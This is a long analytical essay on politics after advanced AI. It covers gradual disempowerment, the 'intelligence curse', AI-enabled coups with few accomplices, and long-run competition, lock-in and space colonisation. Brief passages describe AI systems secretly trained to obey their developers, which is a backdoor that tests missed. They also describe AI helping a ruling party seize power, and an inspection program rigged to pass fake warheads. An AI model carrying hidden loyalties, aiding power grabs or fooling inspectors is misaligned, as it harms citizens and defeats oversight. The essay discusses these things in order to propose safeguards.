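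There is some evidence that governments face more pressure when they have more rivals. *Technological Change and the International System* finds that, over two hundred years, countries adopted new technology faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. It attributes this to leaders' fear that others would attack or coerce them. The finding supports the first half of MacInnes's mechanism, that rivalry changes what governments do at home. It does not show that the changes hurt citizens, and for much of that period they probably helped, because countries that wanted modern industry needed people who could read.

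Some recent models of the race to advanced AI also have two players. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, treats the race as a series of moves by the United States and China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also models two players, though it notes that more states might become able to develop superintelligence and leaves that extension to later work. Two players may be a fair approximation of the countries that could build the most capable systems first, but not of the world afterwards, when many governments would have access to AI good enough to replace their own workers.

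*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* mentions that a ruling party is trying to stay in power as well as compete with rival states. Models of rival states usually treat each state as a single player, so they leave out the relationship that matters most here, between a government and its citizens. A government could protect its country well against foreign rivals and still regard its own citizens as the greater threat.

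### What being needed has secured

In his account of gradual disempowerment, Duvenaud argues that states treat people well because they need them. If so, people should have lived badly when rulers needed them less. The history that the economist Anton Korinek gives in his lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI* fits this prediction. For most of the past, land was scarce and people were disposable. The Industrial Revolution reversed this, because machines multiplied and needed people to run them. AI could reverse it again by making labour as easy to reproduce as machines.

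Rulers before the Industrial Revolution needed people to plough and to fight, but they rarely needed any particular person, because someone else could do the same work. People's bargaining power therefore depends on how hard they are to replace as well as on whether their work matters. This makes the warning more urgent, because people could lose most of their bargaining power long before AI does all the work. For example, a company that still employs a thousand people doesn't have to treat them well if it can replace any one of them with software overnight.

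Being needed has also often failed to protect people. A commenter on *Forging a New AGI Social Contract* rejects the idea of a centuries-old bargain in which workers got income, security and a stake in the economy. American slavery lasted until the 1860s, North America had indentured servants, and well into the twentieth century Ford's managers and security men used violence against union activity, killing workers in at least one case. Slave owners depended heavily on their slaves' work but didn't have to bargain for it, because slaves could not leave or refuse.

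Duvenaud's example of North Korea raises the same difficulty. He argues that North Koreans would have changed their government long ago if they had almost any say in it, which shows how little control people have over some states. But the North Korean government needs its people to farm and serve in the army, and they live badly anyway. The historical claim is more plausible in a narrower form: people do well when others need their work and they are free to withhold it. AI directly threatens the need for their work. It could also weaken their freedom to withhold it, by making it easier to watch and punish anyone who refuses.

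Need may not be the only thing that has protected people. Slavery was abolished even though owners profited from it, so moral conviction can sometimes defeat economic interest. But the moral campaign against American slavery had the support of voters and an army. If most people could neither strike nor fight, they would have to rely more on moral conviction alone.

### The intelligence curse

Oil states offer a possible test, because a ruler who relies on oil revenue needs his citizens' taxes less. The "resource curse" is the idea that such wealth can leave a country worse governed. Drago and Laine apply this idea to AI in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay later adapted for the series, argues that AI that replaces labour will make society care less about people and make those already in power more effective and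 more entrenched.

The essay is mainly concerned with humanity's collective position and whether society can still change, though many readers reportedly took it as a narrower complaint about inequality between people. It uses "capital" to mean factories and data centres as well as money. A newcomer with talent and no money can rise today because people with money need talented workers. If those people can buy the same work from a data centre, the newcomer has much less to offer, and so does anyone who wants to reform a government from within.

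AI could be worse than oil in one respect, because oil money replaces only taxes, while AI could also replace the soldiers, police and clerks who might refuse orders. But it may be safer in another. A company can pump oil in a country with weak institutions and poor infrastructure, while AI needs chips, reliable power and enormous investment. A ruler who wants that investment has a reason to keep courts fair and enforce contracts. But he might do so only for investors, who are few and mostly rich, and leave everyone else with courts that never rule against the government.

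It is also hard to tell whether resources cause bad government. *Institutional Specialization* offers a theory in which trade could explain the link instead. When countries can trade, some rulers share power and establish the rule of law, which lets their economies make goods that depend on good institutions. Others find it more profitable to keep a narrow base of supporters and rely on primary goods, such as raw materials. If so, resource exports and bad government would occur together even if neither simply caused the other, and comparing oil states with other states would exaggerate the harm oil does.

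Following the same country before and after its oil income rises would be a better test, since much else about the country stays the same. Political scientists are still re-examining the older research. The issue of International Studies Quarterly that contains "Anarchy as Architect" also includes a qualitative replication of Michael Ross's 2004 work.

Norway's national fund and Alaska's dividend use oil wealth to benefit ordinary people, so resource wealth does not always make rulers neglect them. But Norwegians and Alaskans still work, pay taxes and vote, so neither government has had to decide how to treat people who can do nothing for it. A government that gets 60 percent of its revenue from oil would still lose the other 40 percent if everyone outside the oil industry stopped working, while one that gets 99 percent from AI companies would lose only 1 percent. No existing state is close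 to that point, so we would have to extrapolate a long way even from perfect evidence about oil.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, gives further reasons to expect a break with earlier experience. AI automates thinking, can spread around the world quickly, has uses in nearly every industry, and matters to national security. Its importance to national security could reduce citizens' influence even in a democracy without oil, because governments tend to keep security decisions secret.

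### What it would take for rulers to be generous

If the economy grows enough, a ruler who cares only a little about people could still keep them comfortable. If world output grew about seventyfold, 1 percent of it would pay everyone on Earth $10,000 a year. Growth also reduces the competitive disadvantage of supporting people. A state with revenue of $10 trillion that spends $20 billion on its people gives up 0.2 percent of the revenue it could use to compete, so a rival that spent nothing on its people would gain almost no advantage.

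The argument is much weaker for people's say in decisions. Rulers of a rich state would risk less by feeding people than by obeying them, because paying people an income takes a known share of the rulers' wealth, while they might lose everything in a free election. Generosity might even help rulers avoid elections, because comfortable people are less likely to revolt.

Rulers who care about doing good might not protect people either. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the resources needed to support one "legacy human" might instead run perhaps millions of virtual beings that seem more sympathetic and morally better. Devoting so many resources to one person could come to look irresponsible. Advocates of special treatment for humans might be accused of speciesism, and such advocacy could become effectively illegal. The fastest-growing institutions would have an interest in spreading this view,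 because they would see people as parasites who interfere with their work.

His scenario depends on an unusually demanding morality. Most people think someone already alive has a claim not to be replaced by a better use of the same resources, which is why hospitals don't kill one patient to save five. A government might adopt a different view if AI systems shaped most public debate, or if virtual beings could vote. But there is no particular reason to expect rulers to become indifferent to ordinary moral rules while becoming more concerned with doing good. The more likely danger is that people who want the resources anyway will use an ethical argument to justify taking them.

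### Seizing power with few accomplices

All of this assumes that those who made the promises stay in power, but Duvenaud thinks gradual disempowerment will most likely end in a coup or something like it. The plotters could be human, a possibility Wiblin had discussed in an earlier interview with Tom Davidson, who studies how people could use AI to take power.

Someone who wants to take over a country today needs many others to help or at least to stand aside. Let *n* be the number of people whose help is essential, and *r* the chance that any one of them refuses. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

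| People whose help is essential | Nobody refuses, if *r* is 1% | Nobody refuses, if *r* is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% |
| 500 | 0.7% | practically 0% |

The table overstates how safe large numbers make us, because real soldiers' decisions depend on what others do and a coup can survive some refusals. But it shows why replacing 500 people with machines that obey five people could matter more than any change in the plotters' wealth or popularity.

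At the July 2025 workshop, Fazl Barez of Oxford listed four features of AI systems that he considers politically dangerous. According to Schaeffer's notes, they take in enormous amounts of data, reach conclusions nobody can inspect, make decisions with no human involved, and act fast enough to bypass democratic oversight. Each could replace people who might otherwise get in the way. A government could use AI to read everyone's messages without relying on informers, and to issue arrest warrants without a clerk who might leak them. If the system finishes before parliament can meet, the opposition may be too late to stop it. Officials can also avoid responsibility for the system's choice of targets if nobody can tell why it chose them.

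People already in office would have the easiest route to seizing power, since they would control the government's AI systems without having to break into them. Political scientists call it a self-coup when a sitting leader illegally takes more power. A company's leaders might also try to seize power if their systems ran much of the army, especially if they had trained those systems to secretly obey them. Anthropic's experiment with planted instructions showed that tests can miss this kind of training.

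The obvious safeguard is to keep requiring many people to agree. A law could require several separately appointed officials to approve any use of armed machines inside the country. If each independently had a 30 percent chance of refusing an illegal order, three officials would all approve it about a third of the time, and ten would do so less than 3 percent of the time. This protection would be lost if one person appointed all ten. Independent inspectors would also have to check that the machines wait for approval and have not been secretly designed to serve a particular person or group.

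Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power, including the developers' own executives and the head of state. This would restore something like a soldier's ability to refuse orders. Deciding what to forbid is difficult. A government could stretch a ban on helping terrorists to cover an effective protest, and Duvenaud thinks officials might keep fully obedient AI while everyone else gets "hobbled civilian versions". A rule against coups would then protect whoever was already in power, including someone who got there illegally. The restrictions would be much safer if they also applied to the government's own systems and courts could check them.

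As with voting shares and independent trustees, people can best insist on such rules while the government still needs their cooperation. Dafoe advises people who want to shape history to work where they have leverage, rather than where structural forces will resist them. A rule that binds all rival states, or that doesn't reduce military strength, should last longer than one that leaves a single country weaker. Requiring approval to use armed machines against citizens seems a good candidate, because it need not slow an army's response to a foreign attack.

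### What would count as evidence

The best early test will come from countries where taxes on wages shrink as a share of government revenue and AI profits grow. If governments protect people because they need them, spending on education and health should fall relative to national income, first for groups that neither work nor have much political influence. If spending holds up through several changes of government, law and moral conviction probably protect people more than Duvenaud expects. The test should follow each country over time and separate cuts in services from lower prices, since a government might spend less on doctors because AI makes medicine cheaper.

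If MacInnes is right, we should also see governments that face dangerous rivals cut welfare and freedoms more than equally automated governments that don't. If both groups change in the same way, competition between states is not the main cause. Patell's result would gain support if two leading rivals both kept expensive protections for their citizens for years after the economic reason for them had gone, and more so if other countries joined them.

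A generous income from the government would be weak evidence that people are still safe, since rulers can afford to pay it and may benefit from doing so. Stronger evidence would be a government that leaves office after automating its army and then losing an election, or one that wants to stop a payment to citizens but makes it because a court orders it to. The clearest warnings would be a leader gaining sole control over armed machines, AI systems refusing to help the opposition organise while still helping the ruling party, and self-coups succeeding with fewer accomplices than before.

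## Does long-run competition leave room for human values?

Rivalry could push a government to neglect its citizens even if no ruler wanted to. Over a much longer time, the same pressure might act on everyone, including loyal AI systems and the people they serve. In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk he gave in San Francisco in July 2025, Carlsmith asks whether anything people value would survive it. Competition favors power, which isn't the same as goodness. If giving up a little goodness always brings a little more power, whoever keeps doing so should eventually win.

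He compares this to an intense job that allows people only as much holiday as keeps them productive. An employer would give no holiday to workers who stayed productive without it. Leisure, joy, beauty and concern for the weak might disappear in the same way. Consciousness might disappear too, if unconscious minds did the same work more efficiently.

Carlsmith assumes that human labour won't be competitive after AGI, and he supposes for the sake of argument that alignment works. He asks whether AI systems that faithfully serve good values would still lose to systems that serve worse ones. His question is about the very long run, so it bears mainly on people's share in that future, and much less on whether people alive today survive or have an income.

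### Races that nobody wants

Some contests leave every participant worse off. Two countries in an arms race would both rather spend the money on something else, and an enforceable agreement would let them. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such cases, because nobody wants the race for its own sake and better technology should make it easier to bargain and keep promises.

The economist Robin Hanson described what may be the largest possible race of this kind. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, imagines colonists who land at a star, build up resources there and launch "seeds" towards other stars. Nobody can enforce property rights over empty stars, so each star goes to whoever lands first. If a colony launches *N* seeds and must launch *A* of them for one to survive the trip, it founds on average

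*G* = *N* / *A*

new colonies at the frontier. When *G* is above 1, some colonists can launch sooner or aim further, accept fewer new colonies, and still grow while pulling ahead of everyone else. Their descendants become the new frontier. This continues until *G* falls to 1. At that point the leading colonies put all they have into launching seeds, and on average only one seed from each colony survives.

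Hanson's conclusion requires colonists whose values differ or can change, colonies that are free to act on those values, and enough time for selection to work. He says other assumptions are also reasonable. Ten years later, in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. If they coordinated well, they could agree to expand more slowly and keep most of what they found.

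### Agents that want only to grow

Carlsmith thinks people often confuse such races with a harder problem. He imagines "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, they might burn all of it to travel 1 percent faster to the next one. An AI that wanted to make paperclips would not want to waste a galaxy, so people could agree with it that neither side would. Locusts have no reason to agree, because they don't care about anything the waste would destroy.

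Suppose two colonists are competing for 100 galaxies, and either can move faster by burning a fifth of whatever it claims.

| | Neither burns | Both burn | Only this colonist burns | Only the other burns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies it claims | 50 | 50 | 80 | 20 |
| Galaxies left to use | 50 | 40 | 64 | 20 |

If both colonists want to use their galaxies, each does better by burning, whatever the other does. But if both burn, each ends up with 40 usable galaxies instead of 50, so a binding agreement not to burn helps them both. Suppose instead that one of them cares only about how many galaxies it claims. It claims 50 whether both burn or neither does, so it loses nothing by refusing to negotiate. The other colonist could offer it up to ten galaxies to agree, since it gains ten usable galaxies if neither burns. A colonist that valued speed for its own sake might refuse even that.

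In the podcast interview *Consciousness and Competition*, Carlsmith also says that people who want to use resources are in the weakest bargaining position. The advantage in speed could also be decisive. A locust that moved 1 percent faster but started 10 million light-years behind would catch up once its rival had travelled a billion light-years. It is unclear whether burning a galaxy would make a locust any faster. Carlsmith says this depends on the physics of space travel, in which he is not an expert.

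### Other costs of having good values

Good agents might also refuse to lie, cheat or steal. This puts them at a disadvantage when cheating goes unpunished, but it helps them when others choose partners by reputation.

Reluctance to use cruel methods could be a bigger competitive disadvantage. If the most efficient political system depended on exploited workers who suffer, people who cared about the workers would have to accept the suffering or fall behind. Carlsmith isn't reassured by the success of liberal democracies, because a century or two of history covers very few of the possible political systems.

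Carlsmith's list overlaps with Christiano's exceptions to the strategy-stealing assumption, which also include people's fragile bodies and the drift of values over generations. Agents that don't care what their descendants value wouldn't need to spend resources preventing that drift. An agent that didn't check whether its methods caused suffering could act sooner than one that checked.

Carlsmith admits that the argument is a little unfair, because he can choose a different rival for each weakness of good values. A rival with terrible aims might have scruples of its own, or vulnerable members to protect. Good values would lose only if a rival without these handicaps appeared and became powerful.

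### How selection could produce such rivals

A locust could appear without anyone designing it. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming, which Dafoe also cites.

Digital minds could evolve much faster than people because they would be easy to copy and modify. If employers kept copying the versions that worked hardest, later generations might become more focused, or more afraid of doing badly. They might also lose traits that didn't help them work, as whales lost their feet. In the most extreme case, which Assadi credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, digital minds stop being conscious because consciousness gives them no economic advantage.

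Competition seems much gentler than this today. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably make those countries less competitive. Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom to make uncompetitive choices might not last. First, most incomes are now well above subsistence, but if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, population growth could eventually use up the surplus. Second, technology now changes too quickly for selection to produce the institutions best suited to any one stage of it, but there would be enough time for this if progress slowed down.

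Carlsmith disagrees with people who argue that more competition should produce more good things because it produced us and much of what we value. He compares us to a middle-sized fish that owes its existence to a process that makes ever bigger fish. The fish can be glad that the process has gone this far and still want it to stop before the next fish arrives and eats it.

Others hope that any superintelligence would discover what is truly good and act on it. Even if there is a truth about what is good, selection could favour minds that ignore it. Carlsmith asks us to imagine a branch of mathematics in which false beliefs made people more powerful. Strong enough selection for power would produce brilliant mathematicians who were wrong about that branch, or who knew the truth and didn't act on it.

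### When competition produces cooperation

*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (San Diego, December 2025) gives a more hopeful account of selection. Millidge points out that plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no one species has replaced the rest. An organism has limited energy, so it can't be the best at everything, and when one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it. He sees this as a natural version of weaker parties banding together against a strong one.

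Millidge thinks human values also came from competition. Groups that cooperated beat individuals who didn't, and affection, loyalty and anger at cheats all help a group cooperate. A society of many AI systems might therefore develop something similar. He lists several conditions for this and explains how AI might fail to meet them or make them unnecessary.

| Condition | Why cooperation depends on it | What AI might change |
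|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Members can restrain any one of their number | One system could become stronger than all the others together |
| Gains from trade | Both sides must do better by working together | Systems with a single aim each may have little to offer one another |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | AI systems may remember far more than people do |
| Chances to cheat | Many moral values exist to prevent cheating | Systems that can read each other's minds may not need those values |
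| Limited computing power | Minds rely on simple rules such as "don't steal" | A system could work out afresh each time whether theft pays |

AI systems may well cooperate better than people, but that wouldn't mean they cared about anyone. One commenter on the keynote distinguished real friendship from friendly behaviour that is merely useful. Someone who is friendly only because it is useful will stop when it no longer is. Another noted that companies keep agreements and guard their reputations, but a world containing only companies would still be dead. A third observed that people cooperate with others of similar power but have treated weaker species very differently.

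Millidge largely accepted this, but replied that competition doesn't always produce goodness and that cooperation among AI systems need not include humans. Plankton are therefore good evidence that competition won't make everything identical, but they do little to show that people would have a place in the result. Millidge suggested connecting human brains directly to computers, so that people could take part in an AI society at closer to its speed.

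Even a world of locusts might have some value. Carlsmith points out that the winners couldn't be mindless pests, because crossing space would take excellent spaceships and a deep understanding of the universe, and any mind that can model itself and its surroundings may be conscious. Their world might have both the variety and the cruelty of nature today. He still thinks the chance of a terrible result is too high to simply let competition run.

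### Patience and the size of the universe

Colonists with good values could also behave like locusts at first, spreading as fast as possible and securing their territory before using it for what they care about. Their probes would need to carry instructions for later, but these might weigh almost nothing. If the instructions slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, it would arrive about four days late after travelling ten billion light-years at close to the speed of light.

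The delay stays small because the expansion of the universe is carrying remote galaxies out of reach, which limits how far colonists can race. Without that limit, even this tiny disadvantage would eventually make the slower colonists lose nearly all the new galaxies. If burning really made colonists faster, even patient colonists would have to do it, and in the earlier example they would end up with 40 usable galaxies instead of 50.

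The effect of selection also depends on the number of generations. If settlers crossed five billion light-years in hops of a thousand light-years, they would go through five million generations. A group that grew faster than its rival by one part in a million per generation would increase its relative size about 150-fold. But *Relativistic Colonization* reports an argument that a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. Selection between galaxies would then have very little opportunity to act. *Space races* draws the same contrast with Hanson's short hops, but notes that its long-range model is not designed for maximum speed, so competition within a civilisation might still lead to different strategies.

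### Whether settlers could hold what they claim

Patient colonists would also need to keep their territory once they stopped racing. They could do this with few resources if space favoured defence. An attacker must send weapons across an enormous distance to another star, while the defender is already there with a star's worth of energy. Assadi adds that in tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another entirely. He compares their inhabitants to hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans, who kept their way of life as long as farmers couldn't reach them.

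A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that space favours defence at about 80 percent, and concluded that leaving locusts alone would lose only about 20 percent of the future's value. The estimate assumes that locusts take almost nothing if defence is easy and almost everything if it isn't. It also assumes that people with good values reach a large share of the galaxies first, because easy defence would also protect any galaxies that locusts reached first. The 80 percent is an intuition about weapons that don't exist yet. The commenter also mentioned a serious objection, that the most efficient structures in space may be too large to dodge an attack.

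Attackers who don't want territory might instead trigger vacuum decay. Physicists have considered this possibility, in which a region of space collapses into a lower-energy state and the collapse spreads at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. The same commenter thought there was perhaps a 40 percent chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger this, and left it out of the 20 percent. If someone always triggered it when it was possible, and the two risks were independent, the share of value that survived would fall from 80 percent to 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 percent. Assuming that someone always would is pessimistic, since other civilisations would try hard to prevent it, but even a small group might be able to do it.

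Writers on space settlement disagree about the danger too. An essay in Nautilus draws on evolutionary biology and international relations to argue that colonising space could make human annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Phil Torres, calls his picture of violent anarchy in space "largely flawed and unpersuasive". It warns that doubts about colonisation could delay or prevent a flourishing future.

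If defence were easy, nobody outside a settlement could stop it from becoming a tyranny or creating vast numbers of suffering minds. Someone who mainly fears such atrocities therefore has reason to hope that defence isn't easy, even though easy defence would help preserve good communities.

### Restraining competition

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require people to restrain competition, at least from locust-like agents. They might forbid anyone to create such agents, or limit military power, reproduction and space travel. He finds these measures frightening and compares them to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him.

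Assadi names three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between many parties, or a strong advantage for defence. If competition would be unstoppable without any of them, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no defensive advantage)

where each probability assumes that the earlier remedies have failed. Someone who gave even odds at each step would have to accept at least a 12.5 percent chance. With 70 percent, 60 percent and the commenter's 20 percent, the minimum is 8.4 percent. Assadi wants to show only that dismissing the danger takes a good deal of confidence, and he leaves open how bad such a future would be.

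A coalition is the most natural way to restrain locusts, because nearly everyone else would lose if the locusts succeeded. Millidge expects a world of mostly well-aligned AI systems to unite against a system with the goal of turning everything into paperclips. A coalition that acted early would need much less force, because it could prevent anyone from building a locust rather than fight one that already controlled a galaxy.

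The coalition would first have to decide who counts as a locust. Carlsmith has become uneasy about the word because using it means treating agents as enemies when they may differ from others only in degree. Many companies and states already pursue growth partly for its own sake. He would like any settlement to include even so-called locusts where possible, though he accepts that some may refuse every offer.

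Competition takes place at every level, between companies, ideas and perhaps parts of a single mind, so stopping all of it would take what Carlsmith calls "fractal totalitarianism". A coalition could instead restrict only some kinds of competition, as present economies do when they ban violence and fraud but leave most other competition alone. A ban on launching self-copying probes without permission, for example, would interfere with ordinary life much less than a ban on valuing growth.

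Even a narrow rule requires inspection, and inspectors can be fooled. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote software that seemed to verify nuclear disarmament honestly but secretly accepted fake warheads. The winning program changed how much data it examined, so that an object with very little nuclear material passed as a weapon. AI inspectors might catch such a trick, but other AI systems would be designing tricks that are harder to detect.

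Restraint could also leave a civilisation weaker than aliens who never restrained themselves. Carlsmith guesses that life is too rare for any aliens to be close enough to matter, but if he is wrong, a peaceful civilisation might still lose to less restrained ones.

### Making a settlement last

A ban on locusts would have to hold for as long as anyone could build one. Some writers therefore turn to lock-in, which means fixing values, rulers or institutions so firmly that nobody can change them later. According to *What is lock-in?*, the physicist Jess Riedel defines it as a single highest authority, run by AGI, whose values stay the same.

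In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AGI would make extreme forms of lock-in technically possible. They think AGI could preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of values, and that institutions built on it could competently pursue those values. In their summary, *AGI and lock-in*, they write that this could last for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

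Preserving the statement looks like the easy part. Suppose each of 21 copies has a 1 percent chance per year of getting a particular bit wrong, independently of the others. If AI systems corrected every copy each year to match the majority, the majority would get that bit wrong about once in 3 × 10¹⁶ years. The values of human institutions have often changed because founders aged and died, and their successors disagreed with them. AI systems needn't die, and Assadi notes that it may be possible to reset one to an earlier state if its goals drift.

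Keeping power is harder than preserving records. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting a million years, an institution must keep its risk of failure below about 1 in 95,000 per century. No government has come close to that level of reliability. An AI institution might, if it had no outside rivals and could foresee internal ones, but a single unforeseen technology could end it. *Weak point in "most important century"* calls lock-in one of the weakest points in its author's case that this century could matter more than any other. Carlsmith also thinks it is far from obvious that anyone could make such lasting commitments while technology was still changing.

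Distance adds another difficulty. Getting a reply from the nearest star system takes more than eight years, so a distant colony must largely govern itself. Millidge therefore thinks an AI civilisation could spread only as far as it could align its own successors. He compares a colony that starts reproducing for its own benefit to a cancer. A central authority might refuse to send colonies it couldn't trust, but it would leave the territory to anyone less careful.

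### The danger of fixing the wrong values

Technology that can preserve almost any values can preserve terrible ones. A dictator could use it as easily as a parliament could, and a well-meaning coalition could make a moral mistake permanent. Carlsmith thinks present morality is incoherent and badly applied, and expects a good future to include conclusions that people today would find uncomfortable. Competition has helped people discover their mistakes by putting pressure on institutions that would otherwise stagnate.

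The commenter's estimate gives a rough way to compare the two dangers. If unrestrained competition would lose 20 percent of the future's value, and lock-in would lose all of it if the values locked in were worthless and none otherwise, lock-in is better only if the chance of locking in worthless values is below 20 percent. If the wrong values would make the future as bad as the right ones would make it good, that chance must be below 10 percent. Someone who expects competition to destroy nearly everything could reasonably accept a much larger risk. The people who lock in their values would probably underestimate that risk, since few people think their own values are wrong.

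A coalition could reduce the danger by making as few rules permanent as possible. It might permanently ban locusts and leave people free to argue about everything else, so that later generations could still correct most earlier mistakes. But enforcing even that ban across many stars would take enough power to impose much more, and the coalition's members would have to trust whoever held that power for as long as the ban lasted.

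Like MacAskill's viatopia, such a plan works only if nobody settles distant stars while others are still deciding. A probe travelling at nearly the speed of light would be almost impossible to recall. People would therefore have to agree on who may launch one, and when, before they agree on what to do with the galaxies.
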